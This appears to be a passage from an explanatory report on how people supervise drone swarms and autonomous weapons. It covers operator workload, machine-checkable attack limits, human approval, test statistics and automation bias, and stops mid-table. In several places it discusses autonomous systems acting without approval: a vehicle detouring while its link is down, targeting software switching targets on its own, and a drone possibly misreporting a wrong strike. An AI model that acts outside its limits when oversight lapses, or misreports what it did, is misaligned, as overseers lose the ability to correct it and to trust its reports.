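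The trials are good evidence that one trained person can keep a swarm of this size doing useful work, but weak evidence that the same person could approve its attacks. The drones searched for printed tags that stood for bombs, doorways and enemy fighters, so nobody had to tell a launcher from a timber lorry or judge who else was on the road. The commander also had a ground crew to change the batteries.

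### Sudden changes in workload

A swarm's size changes during a mission as drones crash, run low on power or join late. In their 2026 study, Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 volunteers recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteer had to say what colour it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

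Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy, but it affected how hard the task felt. Volunteers tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had shrunk to a given size than when it had been that size all along, and an equal or lower workload when it had grown slightly to that size. With changes of eight or more drones, this pattern faded, and accuracy fell when drones were suddenly added and rose when they were suddenly removed.

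The researchers call the results for small changes modest. Their volunteers were members of the public doing a simple monitoring task, and the researchers point out that software could do most such monitoring. In practice, the operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems. Still, the finding about large increases suggests that if one operator has to take over a colleague's drones, it is probably better to transfer them a few at a time.

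Software meant to help operators can also add to their work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, cites research in which frequent automatic replanning raised operators' workload. A program that reassigns search areas every ten seconds might save a minute of flying, but the operator would be unable to keep track of which drone was where. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes software that recommends the operator's next action. This could be useful when 20 requests arrive together, though the operator would depend on the program to identify the most important one.

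### Wingmen: the MQ-28 and the American programme

Wingmen are much larger and more expensive than the drones in the OFFSET trials, and the person directing one may also be flying a fighter. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds, is nearly 12 metres long and has a range of about 3,700 kilometres. On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

In the test, a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet found and tracked the target, then shared the data. The MQ-28 flew in formation with the fighter and adjusted its own course to intercept. An operator aboard an E-7, a large radar aircraft, gave the MQ-28 permission to fire, and the drone then guided the missile for part of its flight. According to a Boeing manager, the operator gave only four major commands: take off, patrol, commit to the interception, and arm and fire.

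The software handled the flying, and a person in the E-7, not the pilot of the fighter alongside, decided to attack. This arrangement makes sense because the E-7 has room for several operators, while a fighter pilot has little attention to spare. If a pilot can give a fifth of their attention to wingmen, 15 seconds of work takes 75 seconds. With a neglect time of 90 seconds, the fan-out is then 90 ÷ 75 + 1 = 2.2, so the pilot can direct two wingmen instead of the seven possible with full attention.

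The count of four commands is limited evidence of a low workload, because it comes from the manufacturer and covers one drone against one target in a planned test. It also doesn't reflect how much work each command takes. Telling an aircraft to take off is routine, but clearing it to fire may require the operator to check the target's identity, the rules of engagement and the positions of friendly aircraft.

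The MQ-28 is still in testing in late 2026, and Australia plans to have it operational in 2028. Boeing is building and flying the second version, Block 2, and plans to start building Block 3, which will carry missiles internally, in 2027. On a typical mission, one operator oversees the take-off and then hands the aircraft over to the crew of an E-7, F-35A or Super Hornet, who give it tasks such as reconnaissance.

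The American equivalent is the collaborative combat aircraft. Two competing prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. The Air Force wants a similar division of labour, in which the crew of a piloted aircraft assigns tasks and software on the wingman determines how to carry them out.

In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon moved most of its drone programmes and its swarm software into a single new office. It left the collaborative combat aircraft with the Air Force because major acquisition programmes follow a separate approval process, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). The Air Force is therefore buying the wingmen, while the new office oversees the software for directing swarms of smaller drones. For wingmen and swarms to take part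 in the same mission, someone will have to make sure they can share data and accept orders in a compatible form.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's most ambitious plan for increasing fan-out is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO). On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme, which it described as software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles "across multiple domains", meaning some combination of air, land and sea (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the programme, said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

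The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) began in January 2026 as a competition with awards of up to $100 million. Companies that fail one round cannot enter the next. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the officers behind the competition, wanted people to command drones in plain language, as they command soldiers, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

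Plain language should shorten each interaction, but it may also introduce misunderstandings. According to Breaking Defense, voice control is probably the hardest part of the project. The publication gives two of the sample orders that the software must interpret. One tells vehicles 1 to 5 to form up in "echelon left", a staggered diagonal line, and the operator can see at once whether they have done it.

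The other order is for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to determine what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what to do when one crosses. A soldier could ask, or work it out from the commander's intent. If the software misinterprets the order, nobody may notice until something crosses the line. The software could reduce this risk by displaying its interpretation for the operator to confirm, but each confirmation lengthens the interaction and so reduces the fan-out.

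Krishnan and Ting propose dividing the work among three programs to make such errors easier to trace. One would translate the operator's words into a small set of permitted commands and check them against the map. Another would match phrases like "the red sedan" to an object in the drone's video, and a third would give each drone its own final position. If a drone then followed the wrong car, the operator could see whether the error came from the language program or the vision program. The proposal is sensible, but they report no tests of it.

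AVO's evaluators are testing the companies' software live to see whether it reduces operators' workload and works with different kinds of vehicle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. For now, the announcement shows what the Pentagon wants, but how many vehicles one operator can manage with AVO is still unknown.

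### Coordination and deconfliction in Ukraine

Much of what people call swarming is closer to deconfliction, which means giving each drone a different target, height or route so that they stay out of one another's way. Drones that truly coordinate react to one another, so if one drops out, another can take over its work without an order from the operator.

Krishnan and Ting's 2014 app at first lacked even deconfliction, the ability to keep drones out of each other's way. When a user sent several drones to one point on the map, they flew to exactly the same coordinates and collided. Krishnan and Ting fixed this by adding a small random offset to each destination, which they admit was a hack. Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, uses a better method. In a salvo, one missile attacks the highest-priority target, the next attacks the second target on the list,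 and so on.

Each Russian V2U attack drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the queue, according to The Straits Times. A red drone might have the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange drone takes over its target. This coordination is limited because it depends on each drone keeping sight of the one ahead.

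Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, handles navigation, communications and route planning for small attack drones that people normally steer by camera. The drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator orders them to strike targets the operator has identified. A Ukrainian soldier with the callsign "Samosud" says that Pasika has been very effective against massed Russian assaults, which may move too quickly for individual drones to stop. Its main benefit seems to be that an operator can keep several drones waiting nearby without flying each one there.

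Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, goes further in combining drones with different roles. In September 2025 it reportedly had its first combat success with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. Because the bombers' actions depend on what the scout finds, the three drones are a swarm, though a very small one. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25, but those tests don't show that a group of that size would work in combat.

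The American company Auterion makes a stronger claim for its Nemyx software. Its head, Lorenz Meier, says that if the group loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target, which would be true coordination. A Pentagon video from January 2026 shows several drones using Nemyx to hit targets in quick succession, but drones with preset targets would look much the same on film unless one failed.

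A large number of drones does not prove that software is coordinating them. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow stretch of the front. Swarming software may have played a part, but hundreds of operators following a good timetable could also produce such an attack. Krishnan and Ting, citing research by CSIS, write that small units in sustained operations still typically assign one operator to each drone. Swarming systems such as Pasika and Swarmer exist but are probably still exceptions.

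### When coordination breaks down

The effect of a lost link depends on how the drones divide their work. In the OFFSET exercise, a building or a tree could block a drone's connection to the network's single base station. The central program could then neither give that drone new tasks nor learn what it had found. A group that allocates tasks by auction has no single base station to lose, but a lost message can send two drones to one place and none to another, as in the quarry example.

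Adding drones also crowds the radio channel. Many designs use a mesh network, in which each drone passes on the others' messages. In the simplest version, every drone repeats every message once, so it takes 625 transmissions for 25 drones to send one update each. For 100 drones it takes 10,000, which is 16 times as many. Better networks repeat messages more selectively, but the problem is hard enough that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, according to The Straits Times.

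Crowding also delays shared information. If messages queue for 20 seconds, each drone steers by where its neighbours were 20 seconds ago. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The drones may then leave gaps in the search or fly too close together. Their operator sees the same delayed positions and may try to correct a problem that no longer exists.

Sometimes the shared information is wrong. The V2U's colour system fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it in the sequence. That drone may then move up a place, and the drones behind may follow it. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones have four targets, and the yellow drone loses sight of the orange one. If yellow takes orange's target and green takes yellow's, orange's target gets two drones and green's gets none, though all four drones are working normally.

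Krishnan and Ting's first app also misled its user when a drone crashed. The map kept showing the drone's last reported position indefinitely, so an operator might have counted on a drone that was no longer flying. False detections can also spread. If the scout in a group like Swarmer's mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, both bombers will have the wrong target.

Perhaps the worst moment for an operator is when the automation stops working and several drones need a pilot at once. Krishnan and Ting report that jamming in Ukraine routinely forces operators back to camera guidance or manual flight. In the fan-out formula, the neglect time then drops from 90 seconds to zero and the fan-out drops from 7 to 0 ÷ 15 + 1 = 1, so an operator who was directing seven drones can fly only one.

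An operator supervising seven drones can fly only one at a time, and even that one is difficult to take over. Someone who has been supervising a search may not know how high the drone is, how much battery it has left or what is just outside the camera's view, and has to find out while it is moving. A force could keep spare pilots ready, but it would need six more for every operator, which would lose most of the savings in staff. Without them, the other six drones can only follow instructions they already have.

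## Setting limits in advance and what remains for the commander

Somebody has to decide in advance when drones may attack after losing contact with their operator. In the coast example, suppose the commander chooses the hill plan, in which the drones wait for the launchers to return to the hills. In a short order, she says that the drones must stop the launchers from threatening tomorrow's convoy and avoid harming civilians, and that she accepts losing up to half the drones. A lieutenant would understand this order, but the commander's staff must turn it into conditions that the drones' software can check using a camera, a clock and a map.

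### From an order to machine limits

The staff might write these six limits, with invented figures.

| Limit | Setting for the coast |
|---|---|
| Area | The hills, except within 1 kilometre of a village or 300 metres of the coast road |
| Time window | 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Target classes | Missile launchers and their radars |
| Required confidence | 0.95, in two pictures from different angles |
| When to ask a human | A person or another vehicle appears within 200 metres of the target |
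| Lost link | Keep searching and recording, but do not attack |

The area limit is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. If jamming shifts the drone's estimate of its position by 1.5 kilometres, a target that seems to be well clear of a village could be in the middle of it. The staff therefore need a margin wider than the likely error, or a rule that forbids attacks once the error grows too large.

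The time window matters most when the link fails, because nobody can then recall the drone. If a drone has permission to attack without a link until 5 a.m. and a ceasefire begins at 3 a.m., the drone could break the ceasefire for up to two hours. The window also prevents the drones from attacking a launcher that arrives at 5:10 a.m. until someone sends them new orders.

A target class is a label that engineers trained a detector to assign, and it can be both too wide and too narrow. The class "launcher" may include a launcher whose crew has surrendered, and it leaves out the ordinary-looking lorry that carries the battery's spare missiles.

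Requiring higher confidence before an attack reduces the number of wrong attacks but increases the number of missed launchers. If the scores are calibrated and every attack only just reaches 0.95, one attack in 20 will hit something other than a launcher, and the chance of at least one mistake in ten attacks is about 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts that chance to about 10%.

Referring a question to a human requires a working link and an operator with time to answer, which limits how many drones one person can direct. The staff must also decide what happens if nobody replies. Two drones with otherwise identical limits will behave very differently if one is programmed to treat silence as a refusal and the other to treat it as consent after 30 seconds.

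The commander has chosen the most cautious rule for a lost link, which lets the enemy protect a launcher with a jammer. She could instead let a drone finish an attack that an operator had already approved, which would help in the last kilometre. Or she could let it choose targets alone under tighter limits, perhaps only in one valley where satellite images show no buildings. If the convoy were two hours away and had no other protection, some commanders would accept that risk.

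### What "avoid civilian harm" loses

The table expresses "avoid civilian harm" as distances from villages, a road, people and vehicles. The software can apply the 200-metre rule for people only to those it detects. If the camera has a 50% chance of detecting each person under the trees, it will miss both members of a couple one time in four. It will not detect a farmer asleep in a hut.

The limits also cover only the harms that someone listed. Suppose a launcher stands beside the pumping station that supplies a village with water. The village is more than a kilometre away and no one is near the pumps, so the limits allow the drone to attack. An officer told to avoid civilian harm might well hold fire, even though her orders did not mention the pumping station, because she knows the village could lose its water.

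The limits also do not account for how one harm compares with another. If a shepherd is 150 metres from a launcher, the same rule applies whether the launcher is idle or about to fire at a ferry with 300 passengers. A person would treat those cases differently, though not everyone would make the same choice.

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a reliable system is not necessarily an ethical one. A system might very reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without ever taking account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers built in safeguards, but it could be more ethical. Ranking the two by hit rate alone would then favour the less ethical system.

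Translating the commander's phrase into numbers also has benefits. A legal adviser can check whether 200 metres is enough for a given warhead, and the commander has to approve a figure before launch. With only the original phrase, a tired officer has to decide at 4 a.m. how hard to try. Soldiers who have just lost a friend may also interpret the phrase less generously, while the software will apply the same distance all night. The staff should keep the numbers, but the commander should not assume they mean the same as her sentence.

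### What people and software decided in Sweden

A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 shows how such limits divide the work. It was part of the ALMA programme for a low-cost loitering munition, a drone that searches an area before attacking. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the aircraft and the start-up Scaleout the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

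People had set the mission's parameters, including the kind of vehicle to attack. Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026) adds in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the AI relied on a map drawn by people. According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the software's role is to select targets based on the mission's requirements and what the drone senses around it.

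Whether the drone "picked its own target" therefore depends on what counts as picking, because people chose the type of target and where to look, while the software chose the specific object. The drone was an autonomous weapon in this test because it needed no human action after the button was pressed, though a person was on the loop as long as the pilot could reach it.

The ranking rules also contain human choices. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test, with a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the target types. The software scored each detected object by criteria that people can change for each mission, and it could switch to a higher-scoring target without human approval. Suppose the score is a target's importance multiplied by the detector's confidence. A launcher with importance 3 and confidence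 0.6 scores 1.8, and a radar vehicle with importance 2 and confidence 0.95 scores 1.9, so the drone attacks the radar vehicle. Raising the launcher's importance to 3.5 would reverse the order, so whoever sets that number makes part of the targeting decision, as does whoever sets the civilian weight in the planning tool.

The ALMA mission is good evidence that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence by itself on a test range. It is weaker evidence that the drone can withstand jamming, because Tom's Hardware reports that it completed the mission without needing communication, but not that anyone tried to jam it. The published accounts do not mention decoys or passing civilians, so they do not show whether the software would have held its fire if it had encountered them. According to Tom's Hardware, there were no known NATO orders for the weapon and no known uses in combat.

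### Approving each attack

People who study command disagree about what remains for a commander to do. The most familiar answer is that a human should approve every attack. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that setting priorities depends on politics and circumstances as well as data, and that a machine's ability to strike a target does not settle whether anyone should want to strike it. He also values human control in fast, dangerous situations, and the "micro-doses of chaos" that inventive crews can inflict on an enemy. His points about priorities and intent are stronger, since software can also surprise an enemy.

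Visser illustrates the arrangement with invented missions. In one, F-35A fighters suppress air defences with Ghost Bats, the Australian drone wingmen. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat recommends a new formation. The mission commander lets the drones make small manoeuvres on their own but keeps the decision to use weapons. In another, two F-35As lose contact with headquarters, and their pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to civilians before firing missiles from a distance.

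In that second mission, attacks can still be approved despite the jamming because the pilots are close enough to decide for themselves. In the coast example nobody is aboard the drones, so if every attack needs approval, an enemy with a good jammer can prevent all of them. Supporters of approval can answer that the rule is worth keeping even so, and that a drone without permission to attack can still find a launcher for a crewed aircraft to deal with later. The rule is also closer to current practice than readers of some headlines might think. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems operating without direct human control typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

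Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, that human approval comes too late. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software has already positioned forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from what is left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that made the software attractive. This is a good argument for giving people more influence earlier, but a poor one for removing the final check, because a late veto can still prevent a mistaken strike. Experiments are needed to show how often people use such a veto well.

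### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the usual demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human command". They take control to mean that an operator oversees a system directly, understands what it is doing and has time to step in. They see little sense in buying autonomous machines and then supervising them too closely for them to act autonomously. Under meaningful human command, a commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve that purpose. Accountability rests on the whole unit's training, testing and rules rather than on one person's ability to stop the machine.

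The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle to evacuate him. The vehicle presents three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly covered, and one slow but well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and prioritises concealment over speed. He wants a report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and a message with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey.

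On a dusty track, the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3%, so it needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through at first, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The story shows how useful a reporting threshold can be, but the commander never says what to do if a report fails to arrive. In that case, the software gives itself more freedom. This is sensible with a wounded man aboard, since waiting could kill him. If the vehicle were carrying a warhead, waiting would usually mean no more than a missed target. A lost-link rule that is right for an ambulance can therefore be reckless for a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues could reply that their commander would give an armed vehicle different bounds. He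 probably would, but then the explicit lost-link rule would be what protects civilians, and how well the vehicle interprets his intent would matter much less.

The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term meaningful human command to this debate in 2023. Her somewhat different version, as Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, uses advance control directives, which set out what a system may do across a range of situations. She modelled them on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. The attraction is that a commander can decide while she is rested, with maps and legal advice to hand, and leave a record of her decision.

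Patients cannot foresee everything. Someone who refuses a ventilator in advance, thinking of terminal cancer, may later need one for a few days because of a curable pneumonia. Doctors and relatives can then consider what the patient would have wanted, but nobody is there to make that judgement for a drone over the hills. Armed forces have one advantage over hospitals, because "do not attack" is a fairly safe default for situations the directive leaves out. That default works well for drones hunting launchers but badly for a system defending a ship, where holding fire may get the crew killed.

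### Handling a machine like a dog

Wood suggests thinking of people who use opaque AI systems as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but she can learn from long practice what it does well and what confuses it, and she is responsible for the decision to let it off the lead. Wood thinks this makes responsibility easier to trace than calling them "users" does. It also gives armed forces a practical standard for using software that nobody can fully explain.

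According to Wood, a handler needs more than one kind of trust. He draws on work by Malle and Ullman that separates trust in performance (whether something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). The right mix depends on the job. For example, a regular army fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would find useless and alarming.

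Drone software, however, may change much faster than a dog does. Scaleout says that engineers can send updated detection models to a whole swarm without manual intervention, and that one battalion's experience of a new camouflage can improve everyone else's models. This is useful against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage, but it also means that a drone could behave differently overnight from the one its handler knew. An army could suspend her qualification after each major update until she has trained with the new version, though this would sacrifice some of the speed that made updates attractive.

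Wood accepts that the analogy with a dog and its handler is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. He wants people eventually to see these systems as collaborators. This is the least persuasive part of his proposal, since a handler's responsibility is clear largely because nobody thinks of the dog as a colleague.

### Building intent into the software

Annett and Giordano propose putting the commander's preferences into the software before the operation so that these affect every automated step, an approach they call synthesized command and control. An officer who approves only the final strike has no influence on how the drones searched 20 minutes earlier. A preference set in advance for staying away from villages could affect the drones' routes, search and ranking of targets as well as the attack.

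They explain the idea in terms of frequencies. A system's behaviour, A(*f*), contains slow parts, such as its lasting purpose, and fast parts, such as its reactions to surprises. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part, as a stereo's sliders adjust the bass and treble. If the two are multiplied, the resulting behaviour is S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). With a weight of 1 for slow parts and 0.3 for fast ones, a drone would stick to its mission and react only weakly to what it met on the way.

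However, some of the most important reactions are fast. A drone that reacts weakly to sudden changes may not break off its attack when a bus comes round a bend. It also cannot carry out 30% of an attack. Annett and Giordano can reply that their weights vary with the situation, so engineers could strengthen the reaction that stops an attack and weaken the one that starts it. But someone would then have to specify the situations in advance and decide how the software will recognise them, which is as hard as writing the 200-metre rule.

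Their article is an opinion piece and reports no tests. It defines S(*f*) inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the figure. Its most useful point is that if command includes designing the software, then an engineer who sets a weight in peacetime is taking part in command and shares the responsibility.

### Machines that direct people

In military writing, a "centaur" is a team in which people direct machines, and a "minotaur" is one in which machines direct people. The names come from myth, where a centaur has a human head and a minotaur has a bull's. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team. The cadets' preference is weak evidence of which kind of team would fight better.

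The case for minotaurs is that the most efficient team may use a program to plan and people to do much of the physical work. Software can compare millions of plans in seconds, but robots are still poor at climbing a ladder or searching a cellar. If the planning tool in the coast example cannot tell from the air what is inside a barn, it might send four soldiers to look.

Those soldiers could reasonably want the order to come from someone who understands what risking a life means and will answer for their deaths. A defender of minotaurs can reply that an officer could sign the order, and that if fewer soldiers die under the program's plans, more of them will die if those plans are refused. That reply is strong if the officer has time to study the plan, but her signature adds very little if she signs 200 such orders an hour.

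A force could also become a minotaur without choosing to. The commander in the coast example still chooses the plan, but if she always takes the software's top-ranked option, the software is in practice directing her.

### What a lieutenant can do

Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on mission command, so it matters how far a machine can replace a human subordinate. They reproduce ratings by Bunker (2020), who judged that competence and risk acceptance apply to machines but mutual trust does not. Bunker's answer for understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative was "yes and no". The rating for risk acceptance seems too generous. Software can calculate a 20% chance of loss and proceed, but it has nothing of its own to lose. A lieutenant who agrees to lead a dangerous patrol will share the danger, so his agreement shows the commander that he probably thinks the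 risk is worth taking.

If the commander sent a lieutenant and his platoon into the hills instead of the drones, the lieutenant might question the order before leaving, perhaps because the farm on her map is now a school. Software can do some of this. The vehicle in the evacuation story repeated its orders back to the commander, and a planning program can report that no route satisfies all its limits. A language model could even write out objections. But it could raise the school only if it had been given that information, and staff would soon ignore a program that objected to everything. People take a lieutenant's objection seriously partly because he may be taking a risk by contradicting a superior.

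The lieutenant might also notice that the order no longer serves its purpose. If the convoy turned back at 3 a.m. with engine trouble and he heard about it, he could see that there was no longer any reason to attack that night. A drone would still be permitted to attack, because the area, time and target would all be within its limits. The staff could add a seventh limit, allowing attacks only while the convoy is within 100 kilometres. This would deal with the engine trouble if the drones had a link giving them the convoy's position. It would not help if an enemy crew decided to defect and drove its launcher towards the commander's troops. The American paratroopers in Sicily were useful because they could work out what their purpose required in a situation their orders did not cover.

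Finally, a court can punish the lieutenant. The threat may make him more careful, and a trial lets the families of anyone he wrongly killed confront him. An air force can ground a drone or have engineers retrain its software, which may prevent a second accident. The "penalties" engineers use in training are numbers that adjust a program, and a bereaved family would not accept them as justice.

Hepworth and colleagues think that fears of a responsibility gap overlook the people involved, since a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. That chain does exist, but whether anyone in it could fairly be blamed is a separate legal and moral question.

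### What 300 successful trials show

A commander who cannot rely on a drone's judgement needs evidence from its test record. Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*) to the power 300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

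The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show it. At a failure rate of 1%, a force that sends 100 drones should expect one failure on average, and has a 63% chance of at least one. For the commander's 24 drones, the chance is about 21%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. She might accept one drone in 100 flying into a hillside, but one in 100 attacking a bus would be far more serious. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials. A single success, such as the ALMA mission, rules out only failure rates above 95%.

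The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers fly 30 missions a day for ten days, and whether the detector works depends on the weather. Their 300 missions are then closer to ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. This is a realistic concern, because Scaleout reported that heavy fog challenged its detection models during the Swedish winter test.

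In combat, the enemy looks for the conditions in which the drones are least reliable. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog alone is almost 10%. An enemy who learned this could move its launchers only on foggy nights. With the same 24 drones, the commander would then have to allow for two failures instead of a fraction of one.

A test also has to give the drone a chance to make the mistake in question. Three hundred hits on an empty range don't show whether the drone will hold its fire when it should. The testers would need to park buses beside launchers, put dummies under the trees and cut the link at difficult moments. When the drone should hold its fire, they would have to count not attacking as a success. If an update changes the detector, some of the earlier test results no longer apply to the drone that will fly.

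### Training and a new command

Commanders will need to practise writing limits as well as giving orders. Hepworth and colleagues want them to train with the machines in realistic conditions, and Visser wants crews to rehearse with their drones until they know what to expect. In a useful exercise, instructors would turn back the convoy or put a school bus beside a launcher after the drones had left. The staff could then compare what the drones did with what the commander says she would have wanted. If the two often differed, she would know that either her limits were badly written or the task should be left to people.

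The United States is making the largest organisational change. On 30 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). For the first year, an interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command. Its leaders are Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who worked on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Hegseth also promised new military specialties so that people can build careers working with autonomous systems.

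According to Mick Ryan (2026), an analyst and retired Australian general, the two-page memorandum behind the announcement gives the new command its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment, and the role of supporting the regional commands that fight wars. Ryan thinks the command could bring soldiers closer to the companies that build drones and encourage allies to learn from Ukraine, which already has a separate drone force.

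The command does not exist yet, and its target date is 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but that the Senate must confirm its commander and some of its budget powers may need legislation. It is separate from the smaller body of almost the same name that U.S. Southern Command, a regional command, set up for itself in April 2026 (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*).

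The Army has moved faster. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, more robotics careers, and autonomous units in branches from armour to engineering. He wants several kinds of system in service by the 2028 financial year, including autonomous artillery and machines that clear obstacles. That leaves little time to train the officers who will set these systems' limits.

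Project Agincourt's leaders say the Pentagon will use evidence to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes them as promising that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and that the evidence will come from competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat is the most realistic test, but its results are often the hardest to assess. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle beyond the range of any other sensor, the drone may report that it destroyed a launcher.

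National Law Review reports that a Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The people who use these machines know what war demands, which is a reason to let them do the testing. But leaders under pressure to field drones quickly would also decide whether the drones had passed. An outside tester should therefore at least see the raw results, including any attacks the drones should not have made.

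## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Even well-tested software makes some mistakes, and armed forces often rely on an officer to catch them before anyone acts. Whether the officer catches them depends largely on how much time she has and whether she can see any evidence that did not come from the software.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. If an officer in the coast example approves an attack on a timber lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, psychologists call this an error of commission. If she overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software raised no alert, they call it an error of omission.

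Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. It may be safer to say that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported it descending.

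People are more likely to accept a machine's advice when they are busy or short of time, because approving a recommendation takes a second and checking it may take ten minutes. An operator who gets 20 attack requests in a minute can do little except approve or refuse them without reading them.

Software's past reliability also affects how well people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If a program has been right 200 times in a row, checking its next answer feels like a waste of effort. Improving the software can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. A visible failure can instead make people distrust a normally reliable system, according to research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz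 and Kahn, 2023).

Training can teach soldiers to question a machine or to obey it. The display also matters because it determines what a reviewer can check. If it shows only a red square marked "launcher", she can't check the label, whereas a timestamped photograph lets her see whether the object might be a load of timber. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get people to verify the answer for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

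### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. The cadets, all future Army officers, were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The course director had emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for taking part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

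Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer.

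The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Its advice was either right or wrong. These variations produced eight conditions, and a ninth condition included no advice. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so about half of the advice was wrong.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer from the picture.

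| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
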